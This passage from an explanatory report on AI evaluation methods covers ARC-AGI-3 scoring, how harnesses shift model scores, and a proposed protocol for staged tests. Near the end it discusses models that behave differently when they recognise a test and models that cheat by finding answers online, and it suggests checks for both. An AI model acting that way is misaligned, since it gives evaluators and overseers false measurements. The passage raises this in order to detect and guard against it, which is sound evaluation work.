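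The real games build up in a similar way, from an easy first level that introduces the basic interaction to later levels that combine several rules. The developers excluded words, numbers and familiar symbols. Except for some easy opening levels, they aimed for levels that random play would solve less than once in 10,000 attempts, so lucky guesses are a much smaller problem than in a multiple-choice test.

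The score depends on how many actions the agent needs. If *h* is the human baseline for a level, roughly the median number of actions among people who completed it, and *a* is the agent's number, then

level score = (h ÷ a)²

On a level with a baseline of 20 actions, the scores would be:

| Agent's actions | Level score |
|---|---|
| 20 | 100% |
| 30 | 44% |
| 40 | 25% |
| 100 | 4% |

An agent that spends 20 actions exploring and then solves the level in 20 more gets a quarter of the credit. An agent that fails the level gets none, and the official test stops any agent that uses five times the human number of actions. Using fewer actions than the human baseline earns a limited bonus. Later levels count more, so in a five-level game the first level contributes one-fifteenth of the score and the last contributes a third.

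Suppose an agent completes the first three of five levels. It matches the human baseline on the first and third but takes twice as many actions on the second. Its score for the game is

(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 1) ÷ 15 = 30%

Unlike MedEVM, this benchmark penalises waiting for more evidence if the agent has to act to get it. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that thinking is not penalised. The best strategy is therefore to reason at length about what each action might reveal and then take the most informative one. An agent can abandon a wrong theory, but it is still penalised for acting on it. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) explains that an agent can restart the current level, but the restart counts as an action. Evaluators don't tell models how they will be scored, so some extra exploration may reflect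 a reasonable guess that actions are not penalised.

The claim that humans can solve all the games also needs careful reading. Ten people tried each game, and the developers accepted a game if at least two of them completed every level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester would score 48 per cent on the public games.

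### From under 1 per cent to over 80

When the benchmark launched in March 2026, no frontier model scored above 0.50 per cent. Two months later, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Scores then rose very quickly. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) records 30.2 per cent in July, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two results for Astra in September, one for each of two harnesses. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports the most recent figures:

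| Model | Released | Standard harness | Provider's own memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Before launch | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The standard harness gives every company's models the same simple interface, and a model can carry forward only the notes it writes in its visible replies. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's private reasoning between actions and summarises the conversation when it gets too long.

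ARC Prize's online results table mixes scores from the two harnesses. It gives one score per model without naming the harness, and lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78 per cent and GPT-6 at 99.95. This makes the whole rise look like the result of better models, although the two scores come from different harnesses. The table also lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72 per cent, almost certainly with the adapter. On the standard harness alone, the best score still rose from 0.5 to 81.2 per cent in about eight months, so most of the original weakness has disappeared even under the stricter conditions.

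With the adapter, Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. Models that understood a game usually completed it with about as many actions as a person. ARC Prize had expected models to solve the games eventually, but to explore much more than people do.

The improvement may be partly specific to puzzle games of this kind. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzles by Guanghan Ning, than on ARC-AGI-3. It scored below that predecessor on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Ning thinks this is consistent with training on similar games, but the test can't show what data Anthropic used. Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that the results don't rule out broader gains in reasoning. ARC Prize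 points out that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

### One model, several scores

In July, OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on simple games even though it could complete *Pokémon FireRed*. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time from its past moves and brief notes. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model produced about one-sixth as much text.

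The same effect is much larger for GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize ran it at six levels of reasoning effort, which control how much the model thinks before each action:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra did better using the adapter with no extra reasoning than using the standard harness with maximum reasoning. The adapter runs also cost less at every reasoning level. On the standard harness, Astra did worse at low reasoning effort than with reasoning turned off. This may be because a model with reasoning turned off does more of its working in the visible reply, which the harness keeps. At low effort, it does some of that working privately and then loses it.

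The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, overstates the harness's role. The harness let Astra keep what it had learned, but Astra still had to do the learning. In OpenAI's test, GPT-5.6 Sol had retained reasoning and summaries and still scored only 38.3 per cent, on public games that are easier than the private ones where Astra scored 99.9 per cent.

Other harnesses give the model a method as well as a memory. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, made models write each game's rules as a program, check the program's predictions against everything that had happened so far, and use it to plan moves. The check forces the model to confront evidence against its current theory, which many of the incident-response agents failed to do. With this harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35 per cent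 on the public games. That score is somewhat inflated, because the researchers reran every game on which the model scored below 80 with more reasoning and kept the better result.

GPT-5.6 Sol therefore has scores of 13.3, 38.3 and 95.35 per cent on the same public games. That range is far wider than the few points that MAI-DxO added to GPT-5's diagnostic accuracy. But a harness that works on familiar games may not work on new ones. In early tests by the ARC Prize Foundation, a specially built harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0 to 97.1 per cent on one game but left it at 0.0 on another. This objection applies less to general memory features, because they contain no strategy for the games and any customer can turn them on.

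Which harness is fairer depends on the purpose of the comparison. ARC Prize now reports results from the two separately, using the standard one to compare models under the same conditions and the adapter to measure what each can do with its provider's features. Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points on the standard harness, but Astra has a perfect score with the adapter. Even a shared interface may favor some companies. The Decoder describes a dispute over whether the original set-up used an older OpenAI interface that lacked features already available in Anthropic's.

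The same caution applies to the coding results, which are weak evidence of how often today's coding agents ask questions. Vijayvargiya and colleagues ran all six models in a single harness, OpenHands, and the newest model came out in 2025. Qwen 3 Coder's failure to ask questions may be due as much to that harness and its prompts as to the model.

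## What a common protocol would have to specify

The harness is only one of the choices that can change a model's score in a staged test. Tests also differ in whether the model can revise its first answer and whether it sees the question first or last, and each test has its own informant. This makes scores from two tests hard to compare, even when both concern the same skill.

No organisation seems to have published a protocol that settles these choices. The protocol proposed below combines features of the experiments in earlier sections. Its defaults are judgements, since nobody has tested such protocols against each other. Numbers taken from published guidance are cited where they appear.

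| Part | Default |
|---|---|
| Arms | The same 300 or more cases, given whole, as a concatenated control and in stages |
| Release schedule | The order in which the evidence first emerged, plus three shuffled orders for 100 of the cases |
| Question | First, with a question-last run on the same 100 cases |
| Commitment | One staged version in which the first answer is final and one that allows revisions |
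| Informant | Stored replies where possible, otherwise one fixed model version that passes a test with planted faults |
| Budgets | A turn limit that fewer than 5 per cent of pilot runs reach, and one limit on computation for every arm |
| Harness | One plain and one tuned, each used in every arm |
| Repeats | Five runs per case in each arm |

### The same cases in every arm

The three arms can separate the effect of rewording from the effect of staging only if they all use the same cases, answer format and scoring.

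*KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows why a common protocol would have to specify whether models receive the evidence in a single prompt or gather it themselves. The benchmark has 333 simulated consultations written by clinicians. From a single prompt, GPT-5.4 and two DeepSeek models diagnosed between 64 and 67 per cent of the cases correctly. When the models had to question the patient and order tests, GPT-5.4 rose to 80.2 per cent and the DeepSeek models fell to 29.4 and 18.0 per cent.

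The cause of this striking spread is unclear because the single prompt contained the patient's history and medicines but no test results. GPT-5.4 may have improved simply because it had more evidence. The DeepSeek models asked about more than 80 per cent of the topics the clinicians considered essential, so they may have struggled with the command-line format rather than the interview.

Tests of active inquiry need a fourth arm because each model gathers different evidence. In this arm, the model finishes a run, then receives everything it learned in a single prompt and answers again. SDBench does not include this check.

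Each run should count only one answer, whereas the experiment by Laban and colleagues counted the best of several attempts. If evaluators drop cases that score badly when presented as a list of shards, they should still publish the results for those cases, because rewording alone can lower scores substantially.

### Order, question and commitment

The original order of the evidence is the best default because it usually makes sense. Complaints come before biopsies, and a shuffled history can be confusing for reasons unrelated to judgement. But evaluators can't tell from a single order whether the result depends on it. To check, they can shuffle only the evidence before the sufficiency point, as in MedEVM, so that the decisive finding always arrives at the same stage.

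Models also change some answers when the same evidence is presented twice in the same order. If 20 per cent of outcomes differ between two orders and 12 per cent differ between two identical runs, most of the first figure is ordinary run-to-run variation, so evaluators need to report both figures.

The prompt should indicate when the model has reached the last stage, which MedEVM's prompt didn't do. At that stage, the prompt should call for a final answer or an explicit abstention.

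People who seek advice usually start with their question, so the main run should put the question first. The question-last run is a diagnostic that shows how much accuracy a model loses by answering early. Any list of candidates should include "none of these", which should sometimes be the right choice. Otherwise a model never has to reject the whole list, which the models tested by Handler and colleagues often failed to do.

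A test that makes the first answer final measures whether the model stops at the right time, while one that allows revisions measures whether it can recover from a bad start. First answers on a test that allows revisions, such as MINT, are therefore a poor substitute for answers on a test that doesn't.

The prompt should tell the model which version it is in and what the penalties are for errors, delays and abstention. The models in *TCM-DiagCommit* may not have been told these penalties.

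### Checking the informant

A program with stored replies is the safest informant because every model that requests the same fact gets the same answer. KlinikeBench does this for some tests. A language model wrote the results in advance, the researchers checked them for hints about the diagnosis, and the software retrieves them unchanged. SDBench's gatekeeper instead generates missing results during the run, so two models that order the same test may get different findings.

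Stored replies can't cover every request. KlinikeBench has 132 stored results for 333 cases, and some requests for other laboratory results return "not available". Conversation is too varied to script, so a language model has to play the patient or client, and the choice of model can affect the scores.

Fang and colleagues used 50 KlinikeBench cases to measure how the choice of model playing the patient affects results. The model playing the doctor succeeded only if it made the right diagnosis, ordered every required test and asked about every essential topic. When GPT-5.4 replaced the smaller GPT-5.4-mini as the patient, Claude Opus 5's success rate rose from 24 to 38 per cent and GPT-6 Astra's fell from 30 to 26 per cent, reversing their ranking.

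Chance may explain much of this. In another experiment in the same study, again with GPT-5.4-mini as the patient and apparently the same 50 cases, Opus 5 scored 34 per cent instead of 24. Because two runs with the same patient can differ by 10 points, a 14-point difference between two patients means little.

The effect of the judge is easier to isolate, because several judges can score the same conversations. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 30 per cent of cases when GPT-5.4-mini judged whether it had asked the essential questions, and in 20 per cent when Gemini 3.5 Flash did. Repeating the scoring with the original judge changed no model's score by more than 4 points, so Gemini 3.5 Flash is probably the stricter judge.

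Asking people whether an informant seems realistic is not enough to validate it, because a convincing patient can still reveal too much or agree with any diagnosis. Thirty clinicians rated KlinikeBench's simulated patients 3.76 out of 5 for human-likeness, compared with 3.45 for conversations adapted from real records, but those ratings don't measure either problem.

In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested whether existing quality checks could detect such faults. They planted ten in simulated users working with AI agents on software, documents and other projects. One simulated user approved broken work, for example, and another gave all the requirements at the start. Sets of checks from three earlier studies detected only five or six of the faults. All three missed a user who favoured one agent, even though this changed the agents'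 ranking. Users who accepted broken work even received higher combined scores than normal ones.

The researchers' own checks detected all ten faults. This is encouraging, but it isn't independent confirmation, because the same team designed both the checks and the faults. The detection rule was also lenient, since a fault counted as detected if any one measure in a set fell reliably. When the researchers compared six simulators, none was best on all three measures: ranking agents correctly, behaving like real users as a group, and matching one particular user.

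The same method would work for patients and clients, but with different faults. Evaluators could make an informant volunteer the decisive finding, withhold a fact that the model asks for directly, contradict an earlier reply or endorse whatever the model suggests. If their checks miss any of these faults, evaluators shouldn't yet use them to certify the real informant. People should also read a sample of the real informant's replies. If they find no leaks in 300 replies, the true leak rate is probably below about 1 per cent.

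### Budgets, harnesses and repeated runs

A turn limit can make a slow model fail cases it could otherwise complete. KlinikeBench normally allows 32 steps, counting questions and tool calls. With that limit, Grok 4.7 succeeded in 22 per cent of 50 cases. Its success rate was 50 per cent with 45 steps, 38 per cent with 60 and 30 per cent with no limit. Its diagnoses hardly improved, and most of the gain came from completing more of the required tests. Four other models showed no change that was clearly larger than chance.

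Grok's scores rose and fell, which suggests that much of the variation is random, but the original limit probably interrupted some of its work. Evaluators can use a pilot to find a limit that few runs reach. Where turns or tests have a real price, they can apply a stated penalty for each one instead of cutting the model off.

The protocol would also have to set a common limit on computation. In a staged run, the model can reason again after every finding, so it may use far more computation than when it gets the whole case at once. If the full-information arm has a smaller allowance, staging can look harmless or even helpful only because the model was allowed more reasoning.

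The plain harness shows how models compare under the same simple conditions, and the tuned one shows what a developer could achieve with some effort. Both have to run in every arm, because if only the staged arm used the tuned harness, the gap between arms would combine the effects of staging and tuning.

Evaluators need to tune prompts and settings on different cases from those they use for the final result. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, recommends exploring the test with two to five items, tuning on 70 to 80 per cent, and keeping 20 to 30 per cent for the final result. With 300 final cases, this would require 1,000 to 1,500 in all. The guidance gives these percentages as a rule of thumb, so a smaller tuning set may be enough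 when expert-written cases are scarce.

The default of five runs per case comes from Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to draft guidance from NIST, the US standards agency. The researchers used five runs per task in their study of 14 models. Repeated runs show whether a model fails on the same cases each time or on different ones. A hospital could avoid using a model on cases it always gets wrong, but it couldn't do this if the failures were unpredictable.

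The full arm, the concatenated control and the two staged versions make four conditions. With 300 cases, five repeats and two harnesses, the total is 12,000 runs per model, before the extra runs with shuffled orders. At KlinikeBench's estimated $0.30 per consultation for Claude Opus 5 and $1.09 for GPT-6 Astra, these runs would cost roughly $3,600 and $13,000, not counting the informant and the judge. A team that can't afford this could run 100 of the cases five times and the rest once.

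### What to report

| Measure | What to publish |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The percentage right in each arm, counting unanswered cases as wrong, and separately the percentage right among answered cases |
| Probability score | The average at each stage |
| Premature commitment | The percentage of cases answered before the sufficiency point |
| Delayed commitment | The percentage answered after it, with cases never answered listed separately |
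| Revisions | The percentage of wrong first answers corrected and of right first answers lost |
| Cost | Turns, tests, money and computation per case |
| Abstention | The rate when the evidence is sufficient and the rate when it isn't |

The last row requires that some cases, perhaps a tenth of the total, never become decidable. If every case has an answer by the last stage, abstaining there is always a mistake, and the test can't reward a model for recognising its limits.

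For the probability score, a common choice is the *Brier score*, which compares the probabilities with what proved true:

Brier score = sum over all candidates of (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for the true candidate and 0 for the others. A perfect forecast scores 0, and complete confidence in a wrong candidate scores 2. In the first section's example, A, B and C have probabilities of 0.74, 0.22 and 0.04 after finding 1. The score at that stage is 0.12 if A is true and 1.16 if B is true. Finding 2 then raises the probability of B to 0.69, which improves the score for a patient with B to 0.14.

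Bayes' rule gives exactly those probabilities, so the score of 1.16 isn't evidence of bad reasoning. Ideal reasoning would average 0.40 over many patients with finding 1. A single score is therefore weak evidence of how well a model reasons, but average scores at each stage can show that it is overconfident early and recovers later, even if its final accuracy looks fine.

Evaluators can collect the probabilities in a copy of the conversation, as in MedEVM. When a patient may have several diseases, they should score each one separately.

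Mistakes in the answer key are especially harmful when measuring calibration, because a model that is confident and right looks overconfident if the key is wrong. When the Princeton researchers used only the tasks with verified answers in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, almost every agent scored better on measures of how well it could predict its own failures. Experts should therefore check the key before anyone draws conclusions about calibration.

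No single row of the table is safe to use as a ranking. Suppose four models each face 100 cases, and the evidence eventually settles every one. The last column charges 5 for a wrong answer and 1 for an unanswered case, similar to the penalties in *TCM-DiagCommit*:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Unanswered | Premature | Accuracy when it answers | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hasty | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60 | 60% | 2.00 |
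| Balanced | 70 | 10 | 20 | 15 | 88% | 0.70 |
| Answers only the five easiest | 5 | 0 | 95 | 0 | 100% | 0.95 |
| Never answers | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | – | 1.00 |

The model that never answers ties for first place if models are scored only on avoiding premature commitment. The model that attempts five cases ranks first on accuracy among answered cases. The balanced model ranks first on both the number of correct answers and the average penalty. The hasty model ranks last on the average penalty but second on the number of correct answers, because that measure counts a wrong answer the same as no answer.

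In MedEVM without the harness, Claude Opus 4.8 likewise gave the fewest early answers of five models and had the lowest accuracy, because it left so many cases unanswered.

The penalties still need a justification from the field. If the penalty for a wrong answer were 10 instead of 5, the balanced model's average penalty would be 1.20, and never answering would be the better policy. Never answering may even be the right choice when errors are very harmful and a human expert is available. Publishing the separate counts lets readers apply their own penalties.

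### Working out the gap

Because every arm uses the same cases, evaluators can compare the results case by case. Suppose a model gets these results on 300 cases, with one run in each arm:

| | Right when staged | Wrong when staged |
|---|---|---|
| Right with full information | 210 | 30 |
| Wrong with full information | 12 | 48 |

The model is right in 240 cases with full information and 222 in stages, or 80 and 74 per cent. The gap is 6 points. The 258 cases with the same result in both arms contribute nothing to it, so it comes entirely from the 30 cases right only with full information and the 12 right only in stages. Calling these numbers *b* and *c*, and the total number of cases *n*:

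gap = (b − c) ÷ n = 18 ÷ 300 = 0.06

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n) ÷ n = √(42 − 1.08) ÷ 300 = 0.0213

The 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 4.2 points, either side of the gap, so the data are compatible with a true loss of about 1.8 to 10.2 points. If staging made no difference, the 42 cases that changed should split roughly evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 30 to 12 would occur less than 1 per cent of the time.

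Treating the arms as two unrelated groups of 300 cases would give an interval of about 6.7 points on either side of the estimate. That interval would include zero, and the evaluators might wrongly conclude that the arms did not differ. The paired calculation is more precise because it removes the differences in difficulty between cases.

Even so, 300 cases are enough only for fairly large effects. An interval half as wide would need about 1,200 cases. On a set of 50 cases, like the one in the KlinikeBench patient experiment, the same rates of disagreement would give an interval of about plus or minus 10 points.

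With five runs per case, each case's score is the share of runs that were right. For each case, the evaluators subtract one arm's share from the other's, then calculate the standard error from the spread of those differences across the 300 cases. Treating the 1,500 runs in each arm as separate cases would be a mistake, because if all five runs of each case gave the same result, the interval would shrink to 1.9 points even though the repeat runs had added no information.

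Related cases, such as several questions about one simulated break-in or several versions of one patient, should also count as a group. For more complex designs, NIST has used a regression method that estimates the difficulty of each item and separates the sources of variation. NIST tested it on results from 22 models and three benchmarks, and reports that it often measures uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

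So many arms and measures also make it easy to find an impressive difference by chance, so the evaluators should name the main comparison before they see any results. The gap between the concatenated control and the staged version with a final first answer is a good choice, because it excludes the effect of rewording.

### What existing tools and standards cover

SDBench offers the most complete public code for active inquiry. An evaluator can fix the gatekeeper and the judge in the configuration, so different teams can test different models under the same conditions. The cases are split into training, validation and test sets, but Nori and colleagues report results on the validation and test sets combined. If a team tuned its system on the validation set and reported results the same way, it would be scoring the system partly on cases it had already used. The code covers questions, tests,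 costs and a binding diagnosis, but apparently not a full-information arm or the timing of commitment.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* is general software for building evaluations. It includes components for multi-turn conversations, tool use and scoring by another model. The institute says it can also run outside agents such as Claude Code and isolate untrusted code. An evaluator could build every arm of this protocol in Inspect, but would still have to decide when to release evidence and what counts as answering too early.

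NIST's draft guidance, AI 800-2, is closer to a standard for conducting tests. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft's three parts, which cover choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting results. The draft applies to both language models and agents, and its public comment period closed in March 2026. The Princeton comment indicates that the draft also discusses repeated trials, sensitivity to prompts, results for individual items and the release of transcripts. All of these are useful in a staged test. But the draft doesn't recommend recording a model's confidence, which evaluators need in order to score the model's probabilities at each stage.

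The International Network's guidance for outside evaluators covers similar topics and gives more detail on tuning. It excludes agentic tests, although the Network considers many of the practices relevant to them. The glossary includes tests with several turns, but the guidance doesn't explain how to schedule evidence or score the timing of an answer.

Two medical efforts address other parts of the problem. *MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025) brings together a wide range of medical tasks, which helps evaluators avoid judging a model by exam questions alone. The tasks mostly present their material in one prompt, so the collection broadens full-information testing rather than replacing it. *New STARD-AI Guideline Sets Global Standard for Reporting AI Diagnostic Studies* (GMJ News, 2026) introduces STARD-AI, a reporting framework for studies of diagnostic AI. It extends STARD, a checklist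 for comparing a diagnostic test with a reference standard, whose structure suits a single result per patient better than a series of changing diagnoses.

None of the six appears to require testing the same cases in full, concatenated and staged forms, or to define premature and delayed commitment. An evaluator could still use Inspect to run the test, SDBench's roles for the informant and judge, and the NIST draft for general reporting.

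### Memorised cases and changing informants

Many staged tests reuse published exam questions or case reports, which models may have seen in training. This can distort the gap between staged and full-information scores in either direction. A model that recognises a famous case from its first two sentences will do well in stages, and the gap will look small. If the model recognises the case only from the complete text, full information will look more valuable than it is.

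A model that scores well when shown only the opening of each case may have memorized the cases, but it may also have made sound inferences or used hints in the options. To test for memorization, evaluators can change the decisive finding so that another answer becomes correct. A model that still gives the published diagnosis is probably relying on memory or ignoring the changed finding.

Hidden cases offer better protection. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a new NIST programme that tests models on data they can't have seen, though it will begin with models that interpret images. For staged tests, a reasonable compromise is to publish the code, the rules and a few sample cases, keep the other cases private and replace some each year.

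Keeping test cases secret doesn't prevent models from learning the format. Fang and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-4B on 1,235 successful KlinikeBench conversations by stronger models. On 50 unseen cases, its coverage of essential topics rose from 39.7 to 77.5 per cent and its diagnostic accuracy from 26 to 39 per cent. Of those cases, 42 had diagnoses absent from the training set, so the model hadn't simply memorised answers. It may have become a better interviewer or learned what this benchmark rewards. A second test with different rules and another informant would help distinguish these explanations.

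Informants can also change over time. Companies update and withdraw models, and the International Network warns that different providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities. If a simulated patient becomes slightly more talkative, next year's models will look better at asking questions. Using an informant with downloadable weights avoids most of this, because evaluators can keep their own copy. If they use a commercial model, they should ask it a fixed set of questions before each round of testing and retest one older model as a reference. A change in either result would show that the test had changed.

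### Models that recognise a test

Staged tests can be easy to recognise. Real patients rarely supply one tidy fact per message, and MedEVM's prompt describes the task as "not a real clinical workup". A model that detects signs of a test may wait longer than it would with a real patient because caution looks safer, or guess sooner because exams usually reward an answer more than a blank.

The paired design removes this problem only if every arm is equally recognisable as a test. An exam question given whole may be more obviously a test than a natural conversation, and a conversation in numbered fragments may be more obvious still. Part of the measured gap could then come from the model behaving differently when it detects a test.

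The International Network advises evaluators to report when a model mentions that it may be in a test and to discuss how this affects the result. It also cautions that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so a count of such remarks gives only a minimum for how often the model recognises a test. A more direct check would be to run some cases twice, once in ordinary wording and once with a clear statement that this is an evaluation. If timing changes between the two versions, the model's behaviour depends on what it believes about the situation. If timing stays the same, the result is only mildly reassuring, since the model may have recognised both versions as tests.

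Models can also cheat by finding the answers online. Evaluators should block internet access unless the task needs it. They should also read a sample of transcripts, especially those in which a model reaches a difficult answer from very little evidence.

### One protocol for different fields

The most serious objection to a common protocol is that medicine, law and software have too little in common. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) acknowledges that requirements and methods vary greatly between fields and that evaluators often tailor them to an application. Several of the defaults above fail outside medicine. The telemetry from a software failure won't fit in one prompt, so there is no full-information arm in the strict sense. A legal question may never have a single correct answer, and in ARC-AGI-3 the agent has to create its own evidence by acting.

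Evaluators can handle most of these problems with substitutes rather than a separate protocol. For a software failure, engineers can select the evidence that identifies the cause and present it in one prompt. For a legal case, lawyers can mark the point at which advice becomes defensible, even if two answers remain possible. For a game, evaluators can write a description of the rules and compare the agent's play with and without it. Each substitute changes what the gap means, so evaluators have to describe the substitute alongside the result.

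Evaluators in every field can follow the same procedure of telling the model whether its answer is final, counting unanswered cases, repeating the runs and comparing the arms case by case. But people who work in each field should set the penalties, define sufficient evidence and write the informant's rules, so premature-commitment rates from different fields aren't comparable. A rate of 20 per cent under MedEVM's rule, which requires the evidence to eliminate every rival diagnosis, could reflect more caution than a rate of 10 per cent in a legal test that accepts any defensible advice.
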